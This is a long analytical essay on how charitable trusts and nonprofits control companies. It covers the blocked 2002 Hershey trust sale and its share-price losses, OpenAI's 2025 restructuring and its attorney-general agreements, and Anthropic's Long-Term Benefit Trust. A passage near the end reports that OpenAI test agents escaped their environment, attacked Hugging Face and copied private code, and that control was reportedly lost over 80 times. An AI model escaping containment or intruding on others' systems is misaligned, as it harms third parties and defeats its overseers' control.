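A trust that keeps half its money in one company takes a risk it could avoid. Suppose ten companies offer the same expected return and their returns are independent. An investor who divides the money equally among them can expect the same return as an investor in just one, with a tenth of the variance. The collapse of technology shares and the Enron scandal reportedly made the Hershey trustees worry about this risk. In December 2001, according to press accounts, the attorney general's office also urged them to diversify.

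On 25 July 2002 the Wall Street Journal reported that the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake. The company's shares closed at $78.30 that day, up from $62.50 the day before. In the town of Hershey, the chief executive told employees the news with tears in his eyes. Residents started a "Derail the Sale" campaign, and six former trustees spoke out against the plan. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was the Republican candidate for governor that November, opposed the sale, as did his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell.

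Fisher first asked the trustees to find another way to diversify. When they refused to drop the plan, he asked the Orphans' Court to make any sale subject to its approval, and then to forbid a sale until it had decided. At a hearing on 3 September, his main witness, a former chief executive of the company, predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close less efficient plants. The witness suspected that the buyer would start with the main factory in Hershey, then nearly a hundred years old.

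The two sides disagreed about whom the trust was meant to benefit. Fisher's office conceded that the trust's holdings were imprudently concentrated in one company, but saw no need to change this within weeks. It argued that the public at large is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that injures the public. The trustees replied that a charitable trust benefits the public by achieving its stated purpose, which here was to run a school. They said that jobs at a company the trust happened to own were not part of that benefit.

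The judge granted an injunction on 4 September, relying on the "symbiotic relationship" between the school, the company and the community and on the likelihood of job losses. The judge also noted that the trust's income had always exceeded the school's expenses, and concluded that no foreseeable need required the sale. Legal experts quoted in the press expected an appeals court to overturn the injunction.

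While the appeal was pending, Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion in cash and shares, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion, or about $75 a share. The trustees' chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at home. On 17 September the trustees argued for ten hours, then voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The next day the appeals court upheld the injunction by four votes to one, and Hershey's shares fell to $65.00.

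Fisher claimed in television advertisements that he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs, but he lost the election by almost 10%. In mid-November he announced that ten trustees would leave the board, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. All four replacements came from central Pennsylvania.

The day after the election, the outgoing governor signed a law that Fisher's office had begun drafting during the dispute. It requires trustees of charitable trusts to consider how their decisions about an important local business would affect the community. If a trust received control of a publicly traded company from its settlor, the trustees must notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling that control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary either to keep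 the company viable and prevent a significant loss to the trust, or to avoid harm to the charitable purpose. A generous offer for a healthy company would probably not meet that test.

### What the sale was worth

Klick and Sitkoff used the company's share price to estimate what the trust and other shareholders lost. Share prices move with the whole market, so a rise on the day of some news does not prove that the news caused it. An abnormal return is the part of a share's return that its usual relationship with the market does not explain.

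To calculate it, they first compared Hershey's daily returns with those of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the 100 trading days before the sale plan became public. They fitted a straight line to the data:

expected Hershey return = λ + φ × market return

Here λ is a constant, and φ measures how strongly Hershey shares usually moved with the market. The abnormal return on any day is the actual return minus the expected one.

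| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Press reports the sale plan | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% |
| 4 September | Judge grants the injunction | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% |
| 18 September | Markets open after the trustees give up | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

(The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The July jump was about 21 times the standard deviation of Hershey's abnormal returns in the earlier period. In a study of one company, noise can look like a real effect, so Klick and Sitkoff repeated the calculation for 600 randomly chosen days in other periods. The movements on 25 July and 18 September still stood out clearly, but the fall after the injunction was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. Three competitors' shares also rose unusually on 25 July, and adjusting for that reduces Hershey's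 abnormal return that day to 22.6%.

Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth and preserved about $850 million in agency costs within the trust. Agency costs are losses that arise because the people managing property have different incentives from those it is meant to benefit. The $850 million was about 15% of the trust's value, or $67,000 for each resident of the town. It is roughly the trust's share of the $2.7 billion, since the trust owned about 32% of the company, and not an additional loss.

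The $850 million estimate is reasonable as a rough size but not as a precise loss, because the share prices and bids suggest a wide range around it. At the end of July 2002 the trust's Hershey stock was worth $3.34 billion at about $78 a share, so it held roughly 42.6 million shares. The rise on 25 July added about $670 million to the value of that holding, and the fall on 18 September removed about $375 million. But if Wrigley would have paid $89 a share, the trustees gave up about $1 billion compared with the $65 at which the shares closed after the vote.

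The $2.7 billion is harder to interpret as a loss to society. A buyer might pay more for a company because it expects to run it better, or it might overpay just to grow larger, in which case its shareholders lose what Hershey's shareholders gain. Some of the price might reflect plans to cut jobs, which would move money from workers to investors. Klick and Sitkoff answer that the trustees passed up money whatever the reason for the premium. That is a good argument about the trust's finances, but it does not show whether Pennsylvania as a whole was worse off.

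### Whether Hershey meant to protect the town

Opponents of the sale thought the value of the school's investments, which the study used to measure success, was too narrow a measure of what Hershey wanted. He had started building a factory and a town around it before he had perfected his recipe for milk chocolate. His deed required the school to stay in the township permanently and gave preference to orphans from the three nearest counties. If he saw the school, the company and the town as one project, he might well have turned down $850 million to keep them together.

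The deed does not support that conclusion. It devoted the trust's income exclusively to the school, gave the trustees "full power and authority" over investments and did not require them to keep the company. Hershey lived until 1945, and a 1933 amendment changed the admission rules without adding any duty to the town. Mrs Buck, by contrast, named Marin County in every one of her wills. An American Law Institute draft uses an example closely based on the Hershey trust, and concludes that the board may sell because keeping control for the town's benefit is not one of the charity's purposes.

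The trustees were therefore right about the deed, but the $850 million is weaker evidence than it seems that the attorney general hurt needy children. The school already had more income than it spent, so extra money would have helped more children only if the trustees had also expanded the school, which they had hardly done for decades. The better argument for selling was that it would have protected the trust against a collapse in the company's shares.

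No such collapse has ruined the trust. It grew from $5.8 billion in July 2002 to about $23.6 billion in October 2026, or about 6% a year after paying for the school, according to *In 1918, Milton Hershey Quietly Put About $60 Million In Stock Into A Trust* (Tiarsmith, 2026). That growth does not prove that the risk was sensible. The town did not get complete security either, as the company announced layoffs, plant closures in the United States and a new factory in Mexico in 2007.

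### Later bids for the company

In 2016 Mondelez offered $23 billion for Hershey, whose directors unanimously rejected the bid. Fortune (2016) reported that the trust nevertheless looked more vulnerable than before, because the attorney general's office was investigating it and the attorney general was in political trouble.

That investigation ended in a settlement a month after the bid. Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016) reports that the settlement limited trustees' terms to ten years, capped their pay at $110,000, and required the board to grow from 10 members to 13. The attorney general also gained the right to 30 days' notice of new appointments. A former member of the alumni association's board told Fortune that trustees with financial backgrounds would probably want to pursue a very good offer. Mondelez dropped its bid at the end of August.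 The trust had opposed the deal, and with about 80% of the votes it could block any buyer.

Mondelez tried again to buy Hershey in 2024. The trust rejected the offer as too low, according to unnamed sources in Transport Topics' *Hershey’s Main Owner Rejects Mondelez’s Offer as Too Low*. FoodNavigator-USA's *Hershey rejects Mondelēz’s acquisition bid* (2024) gives the same reason. A refusal over price suggests that the trustees do not think they must keep the company forever. If they agreed to a price, the attorney general could still use the 2002 law to make them justify the sale in court.

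The trust's control looks secure in 2026. Hershey's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 148.1 million common shares and 54.6 million Class B shares, which give the trust its extra votes but make up only 27% of the total. In July the trust sold about $5.5 million of common shares, according to Arkolith's *Hershey Trust Co Trustee In Trust For Milton Hershey School* (2026). The sale slightly reduced the trust's dependence on the company and did not threaten its control. On 3 December Hershey (2026) announced that it was buying another company, BUILT Brands.

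### How many people oversee charities

Few charities get as much attention as Hershey. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, surveyed the offices responsible for charities in 56 jurisdictions: the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and five territories. Nearly a third had less than one full-time-equivalent employee for charity oversight, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Many States Don’t Have a Full-Time Charity Regulator, Report Says* (2016). The offices did more enforcement work on fundraising abuses than on problems with trusts or governance. The NonProfit Times reported from the preliminary findings that staffing had been stable since the recession of 2007–09, so recent cuts alone don't explain the low numbers.

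A later Urban Institute brief used the same survey to show that an office's staffing level was related to how much outreach and enforcement it did. Small offices can get some help from one another. *Charitable Oversight*, an article on the work of state regulators, describes a national association whose yearly conference includes private sessions where officials discuss current problems.

The staffing figures are now ten years old, and newer comparisons have focused on the law. Lott led work on a Regulatory Breadth Index, which scores more than 40 features of each state's charity regulation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. This kind of index can show whether a state requires charities to file detailed reports, but not whether anyone reads them.

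Outsiders matter more when an attorney general's office has few staff. The Hershey alumni brought their complaint to the attorney general and helped pay for the investigation, which an office with one part-time lawyer could hardly have managed alone. People will be less willing to help in this way if they know they cannot challenge the result.

If a trust held a large stake in an AI company, the attorney general's office would more likely lack the expertise to oversee it than neglect it. A state lawyer who spends most days on fraudulent fundraising may struggle to judge whether trustees have sold shares for too little or accepted weak safety commitments, and would have to rely heavily on what the trustees and the company disclose. Neglect is probably not the main risk, because journalists and competitors would be watching the trust.

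### Does the attorney general protect the purpose?

Legal scholars have long worried that an attorney general may ignore charities because supervising them wins few votes, or may step in for political reasons when a case becomes famous. The law professor Evelyn Brody, whom Klick and Sitkoff quote, notes that cynics see attorneys general as aspiring governors.

Pennsylvania's wider record with Hershey is more mixed than Fisher's lawsuit suggests. The attorney general's office pressed the trustees to diversify in 2001, and in 2002 it negotiated rules against conflicts of interest, which it agreed to undo a year later. In 2016 it limited trustees' pay and terms. In 2020 Attorney General Josh Shapiro welcomed a plan to spend more of the trust's accumulated income on early childhood education. He had pushed for such spending, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Shapiro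 Comments on Hershey Trust Proposal to Serve More Children* (2020). Supporting the plan was much closer to the founder's purpose than stopping the sale had been, and it addressed the trust's most obvious fault, which was having too much money for too few children.

Most of these interventions helped the school without harming local voters. The 2002 sale was the only time the school's financial interest conflicted with the interests of thousands of workers and their neighbours, and the attorney general sided with the neighbours. Rendell also opposed the sale, so Fisher's personal ambition was probably not the only cause. Any candidate for statewide office would have felt the same pressure.

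The attorney general's power therefore protects the founder's purpose in ordinary disputes, but it becomes a political veto when a decision threatens local jobs. Some founders might welcome the veto. If Hershey had wanted the trust to keep the company for ever, the 2002 lawsuit and the law that followed would have served him better than most clauses in a deed. But he never wrote down such a wish, and a founder who wants trustees to be free to sell faces the same veto.

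This matters for an AI trust meant to benefit people everywhere, because nearly all of them would live outside the state that supervises it. The attorneys general who made agreements with OpenAI answer to voters in Delaware and California. If the trustees of an AI benefit trust wanted to sell their shares to pay for health care in poor countries, and the buyer planned to close offices in the trust's home state, the employees could press the attorney general to block the sale, as the people of Hershey did. The patients would have no vote in that state and no standing to sue.

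## Whether founders and insiders can undo their own commitment

Attorneys general, judges and heirs act on a trust from outside, but founders and the managers of their companies can weaken a charitable commitment from inside, often without breaking any term of the deed. OpenAI, whose nonprofit is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, is the main test of how well the law restrains such insiders.

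### What an irrevocable deed leaves open

Founders can undo their commitment most directly by using a power they wrote into the deed. An irrevocable deed prevents the founder from taking the property back. It also prevents changes to the terms unless another clause allows them, so a founder could truthfully call a trust irrevocable and still have the power to change what the money is for.

A founder who chooses the trustees has a great deal of influence even without a power to amend the deed. Suppose a founder puts $10 billion of company shares into an irrevocable trust for medical research and keeps the right to appoint and dismiss the trustees. The trustees must follow the deed, but it will probably let them decide when to sell the shares, how to vote them and how much to spend each year. Trustees who know the founder can replace them are unlikely to resist the founder's wishes on these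 decisions.

A nonprofit corporation has no trust deed that its founders could make irrevocable, and its directors can usually amend its charter. They can change the purposes of future work more easily than they can free property the charity already holds, because an attorney general can argue that donors gave that property for the old purposes. If a cancer research charity rewrote its charter to support business schools, it might still have to spend its old gifts on cancer research.

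Insiders can also weaken their commitment without changing the documents, by appointing the same directors to the charity and the company it is supposed to supervise. The same people then negotiate for both sides of any deal between the two. They still owe duties to the charity, but none of them has a strong reason to argue for its interests.

A charity can lose influence over a company even while it keeps every share. If it owns 26 of the company's 100 shares and the company sells 25 new ones to investors, its stake falls to 20.8%. That may be a fair exchange if the investors pay full price, since the charity then owns a smaller part of a richer company, but its share of the votes still falls. If all the charity's wealth is in shares that pay no dividend, it may also lack the cash to hire anyone to check what the company is doing.

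An irrevocable deed reliably blocks only one of these routes, revocation. To block the others, a founder has to give up the power to choose trustees, forbid changes to the charity's purpose and keep the company's managers off its board. Otherwise, the public depends on an attorney general objecting in time.

### OpenAI's change of plan

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, according to papers that OpenAI (2017) lodged with California's charity registry. It was a non-stock corporation, meaning that it had no shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by a coalition that opposed the later restructuring, quotes the charitable purpose in its articles: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.)

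In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It controlled the subsidiary's management, capped what investors could earn, and had a right to all profits above the caps.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The new company would have run the business, while the nonprofit would have hired its own staff and funded charitable projects in health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder. It would have kept its charitable money but lost its power over AGI development.

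OpenAI had no deed that forbade this. The main obstacle was that it held its assets for charitable purposes, which gave two attorneys general a say: Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it operated. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, after news of the plan. Her office says it represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity.

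In May 2025 OpenAI announced a different plan that left the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The attorneys general have an interest in taking credit, but their critics at Not For Private Gain call the final outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

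The revised plan did not satisfy those critics at first. Under the old structure, the subsidiary's directors had to put the mission above everything else. Not For Private Gain warned that directors of a public benefit corporation would have no such duty unless the company's certificate included it. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) replied that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

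### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. The table condenses a comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission rank above profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
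| Nonprofit's control of the company | Control of management | None | Appoints the board and approves safety decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, beyond the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity and all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's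 board settles any disagreement about what that includes.

The attorney general also gained some continuing oversight. The nonprofit's board members must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or a reduction in the nonprofit's right to choose directors. The attorney general can hire experts to study such a proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

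These terms are weaker than they first appear, because the memorandum entitles California to notice of a change but doesn't let it refuse one. An attorney general who opposed a change would have about three weeks to go to court and would have to rely on ordinary charity law. California and OpenAI can also end the memorandum if both consent in writing, much as Pennsylvania's attorney general and the Hershey trustees undid their agreement.

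The nonprofit's own purpose has less protection than the company's. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's mission will stay the same "as of the Recapitalization", and the 21-day rule covers changes to the company's mission but does not mention the nonprofit's. Delaware's terms are a little firmer. They describe the mission as remaining in place after the recapitalization and require advance notice of significant governance changes.

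The memorandum also protects California's economic interests. Its opening paragraphs mention thousands of jobs, state and local taxes, and more than a billion dollars a year of benefit to the state's economy. OpenAI agrees to keep both headquarters in California, as long as that is consistent with the mission and the directors' duties, and must give notice before moving either one. None of this harms the mission today, but if the nonprofit ever decided that humanity needed a smaller OpenAI, the attorney general would face the same kind of local pressure as the attorney general who stopped the Hershey sale.

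California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first. Jennings said the agreement required safety and security to take priority. Critics told CalMatters in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the agreement had many gaps.

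### The shares that choose the board

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. While it holds these shares, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares, or create new shares that vote on directors (with an exception for one existing class of stock). The last restriction matters most for dilution, because the company can sell ordinary shares to new investors for years without weakening the Foundation's power to appoint the board.

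Other shareholders can push back only by voting to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, removing a director this way takes a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, and the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carried one vote and the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to be in favor. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 20%, about 83% would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, so shareholders could remove a director they found too cautious but could not install one of their own.

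Class N shares are separate from the Foundation's 26% stake. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) point out that the Foundation could sell its entire stake and still choose the board. They present this as a risk investors should know about. For the charity, it is an advantage that the Hershey trustees lacked in 2002, when selling their stake meant giving up control of the company. The Foundation could sell shares to protect itself against a fall in OpenAI's value, or to pay for a large programme of grants, without losing control.

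The weak point is that the memorandum lets the Foundation's board give the Class N shares away. This would presumably count as a change of control and trigger the 21 days' notice, but no outsider has to agree to it. The Foundation also keeps its approval rights only as long as it holds the shares.

A stock market listing could create pressure to give up the Foundation's right to choose directors and the safety committee's contractual rights. Investors who dislike these rights would have a strong reason to ask for their removal, or to pay less for the shares. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027 or sooner, and has asked OpenAI to confirm that both sets of rights will survive. Aguilar and Bracy expect OpenAI to be the first American charity of its kind to take a company it controls public.

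### What the charity gave up and what it spends

The Foundation also exchanged its right to all profits above the caps for a 26% stake in OpenAI. The stake has value as long as the company does, but the old right would have been worth little unless OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale.

OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so this comparison uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose the old terms gave the nonprofit 2% of the first $500 billion of profit and everything after that. If the company made $400 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would receive $8 billion under the old terms and $104 billion with a 26% stake. If it made $5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive about $4.5 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The old terms give the nonprofit more once lifetime profit passes about $660 billion. The new terms favour the charity if OpenAI becomes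 a very large but otherwise ordinary company, but they may give up most of the gains if profits are extreme, which is the case OpenAI's founders created the nonprofit for.

OpenAI narrowed that gap by adding a warrant, a contractual right to further shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation receives "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Outsiders can't value the warrant properly without knowing how many shares it covers. Not For Private Gain also objects that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for fast growth, when the nonprofit has to decide whether to hold a model back.

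In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, defends the exchange by arguing that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, and that its stake will be worth more as the company succeeds. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes this link between company and charity as "not a flaw but a feature" in OpenAI's eyes. The link also leaves almost all of the charity's wealth in a single company, the kind of concentration that worried the Hershey trustees.

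Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, reports figures from the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of December.

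That ratio makes the Foundation look less generous than it was, because it received the stake only two months before the year ended. Its giving has since increased, and by December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the assets in the filing. The 5% rule would require a private foundation of that size to pay out about $8.4 billion a year, but it doesn't apply to the Foundation, which counts as a public charity. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill supports that classification in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, but it announced no timetable with the pledge.

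Not For Private Gain notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he expects the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, the years in which money could do most for the mission may already have begun. That would weaken the argument for spending slowly because the stake could grow much faster than most investments.

Insiders can also leave a charity with less to spend on its mission by having it pay the company's expenses. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses, and Not For Private Gain questions why the Foundation paid for something OpenAI might have funded itself.

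Much larger sums depend on OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake. OpenAI has not explained where its own shares would come from, and the same people would decide for both the Foundation and the company. If the company issued new shares, every owner's stake would shrink slightly, and the Foundation's would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the Foundation gave up existing shares instead, its stake would fall to 21% and the other investors would lose nothing.

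### The same people on both boards

When OpenAI restructured, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. But a charity's power to dismiss a company's directors is much weaker if its own directors would have to dismiss themselves, although two boards with different members could have paralysed the company in a dispute.

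In July 2026 OpenAI added the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Their companies are large enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board alone. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors then sat only on its board.

The appointment came about six weeks before a deadline in the agreements, which required a second Foundation-only director within a year. California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, so the requirement could have meant that someone already on both boards would leave the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsh review of the first year by campaigners, nevertheless accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, though it calls this the bare minimum.

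The *Report Card* also objects to directors' private business interests, many of which came to light in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. About two months after the October agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A contract with a director's company can still benefit OpenAI, but a majority of the company's directors must be independent, and the memorandum lets the board itself decide who qualifies.

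Whether the nonprofit has used its powers is a better test of its control than who sits on its board. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group that had asked the attorneys general to reject the plan, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. Later evidence counts against the strongest version of that claim. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the safety committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. The public does not know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

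Taylor's testimony at the same trial was less reassuring. He said the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research staff, so this was not a full account of the nonprofit's role. But it is close to the division of labour in the December 2024 plan, which the attorneys general had refused to accept.

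As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The safety committee consists of part-time directors. The Foundation had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only in March. The agreements entitle it to as many people as it reasonably needs at the company's expense, but its board has to request them from the company, and nine of the board's 11 members also sit on the company's board.

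The *Report Card* criticises OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, which is also critical of OpenAI, rates it as compliant with its promise to leave the mission unchanged. The agreements protect the mission in the certificate of incorporation, but OpenAI can word its mission differently elsewhere without amending the certificate.

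### What the attorneys general did next

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, running code on Hugging Face's servers and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The agreements covered this kind of risk. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as potentially noncompliant with its promise to consider only the mission in safety decisions, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what the safety committee had heard about earlier escapes.

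In response, Delaware's attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). California's attorney general sued the Foundation and the company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

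These actions are evidence against the common fear that attorneys general would approve the restructuring and then lose interest. They are weaker evidence that the October agreements work, because the complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which the state could have used against a company with no charitable owner. A court order under those laws could make OpenAI test its models more safely, but it would not by itself make the Foundation's board more independent or require it to hire its own staff.

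The suit also puts the attorney general in an odd position, because California supervises the Foundation to protect its charitable assets but is now asking a court for civil penalties that the Foundation might have to pay out of those assets. Making the company pay would be easier to reconcile with the state's supervisory role, although the Foundation would still bear part of the cost as a shareholder.

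California could still enforce the memorandum directly. The San Francisco court where it filed the complaint also has jurisdiction over disputes about the memorandum. The attorney general relied on what OpenAI had told the office when agreeing not to object to the restructuring, and expressly reserved all other rights. If OpenAI had withheld something material, the state could argue that it was no longer bound by its promise not to object. Unwinding the restructuring would be far harder after a stock market listing, because thousands of new investors would own shares they had bought relying on it.

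### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and donated to it in its early years. He later sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming among other things that they had breached a charitable trust by turning the project towards private profit. If the claim had succeeded, other founders and managers would have seen that a donor, as well as an attorney general, could hold them to a charitable promise.

The October 2025 agreements did not end the case. California's memorandum states that it does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation. Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI’s unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

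Musk's lawsuit, which sought $150 billion, went to trial in a federal court in California in the spring of 2026. The jury rejected it in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and the restructuring stayed in place.

Musk clearly lost, but the verdict did not establish that donors cannot enforce a charitable gift. A jury decides the facts of one dispute, and its verdict does not bind other courts. Jurors can reject a claim like this because no trust existed, because nobody broke its terms or because the donor sued too late, and none of those findings would prevent a different donor from suing. Judges decide who has standing as a question of law. The answer varies between states, and some California decisions favour donors.

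A donor to a nonprofit corporation is usually in a weaker position than a settlor who signed a deed, because the donor has to show that the gift came with conditions a court can enforce and did not simply join the charity's general funds. A written agreement made at the time of the gift is much better evidence of such conditions than later memories of what the founders said to one another. Musk also owns a rival AI business, and courts are wary of letting private people with such mixed motives speak for the public.

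Even so, the lawsuit revealed information that the attorneys general had not. Kolter and Taylor testified at this trial, which also produced much of what the public knows about directors' business interests. The Hershey alumni never got to question trustees in front of a jury because their case ended when they were found to lack standing. By September 2026, OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report on the mission, and nothing about its regular meetings with the attorneys general was public.

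## A trust that controls a company's board

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has tried to bind itself to a public mission without using a charity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware purpose trust, so it needs neither beneficiaries nor a charitable purpose. The trust holds one special share, which lets its trustees protect the mission by choosing most of Anthropic's directors. Unlike OpenAI's foundation, it has no claim on the company's profits, so it has nothing to distribute.

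### Votes without money

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had described its share structure a month earlier in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before offering shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the share classes work.

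| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
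| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would cut their combined stake to about 2% but leave them with 50.1% of the general vote.

The trust has votes but no money. Anthropic set aside money for the public in its own Public Benefit Fund, to which it gave 846.8 million nonvoting Class N shares, about 5% of the company. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the fund can give to nonprofits or support the mission in other ways. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected in October, the shares would be worth about $75 billion.

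This separation spares the trustees the conflict of interest that OpenAI's foundation faces, since their trust loses no money when they choose caution. But if a rival drove Anthropic out of business, the trustees would have no assets to pursue the mission elsewhere. Anyone who wanted to share AI wealth with the public would need a separate fund with its own legal protection.

### How the trustees use one share

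Like OpenAI's operating company, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic said this status was not enough because the law allows directors to weigh the public interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. The trust adds a stockholder with no financial reason to prefer profit.

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders normally choose the other three through their Class F share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus, so their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice.

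If the board planned to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous, the trustees could remove the four directors they had elected and appoint others who would vote against the release. Bilanz describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but this power is probably indirect. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, mentions only a right to advance notice of certain major actions. The safety committee at OpenAI's foundation can stop a release directly, which is faster than replacing directors.

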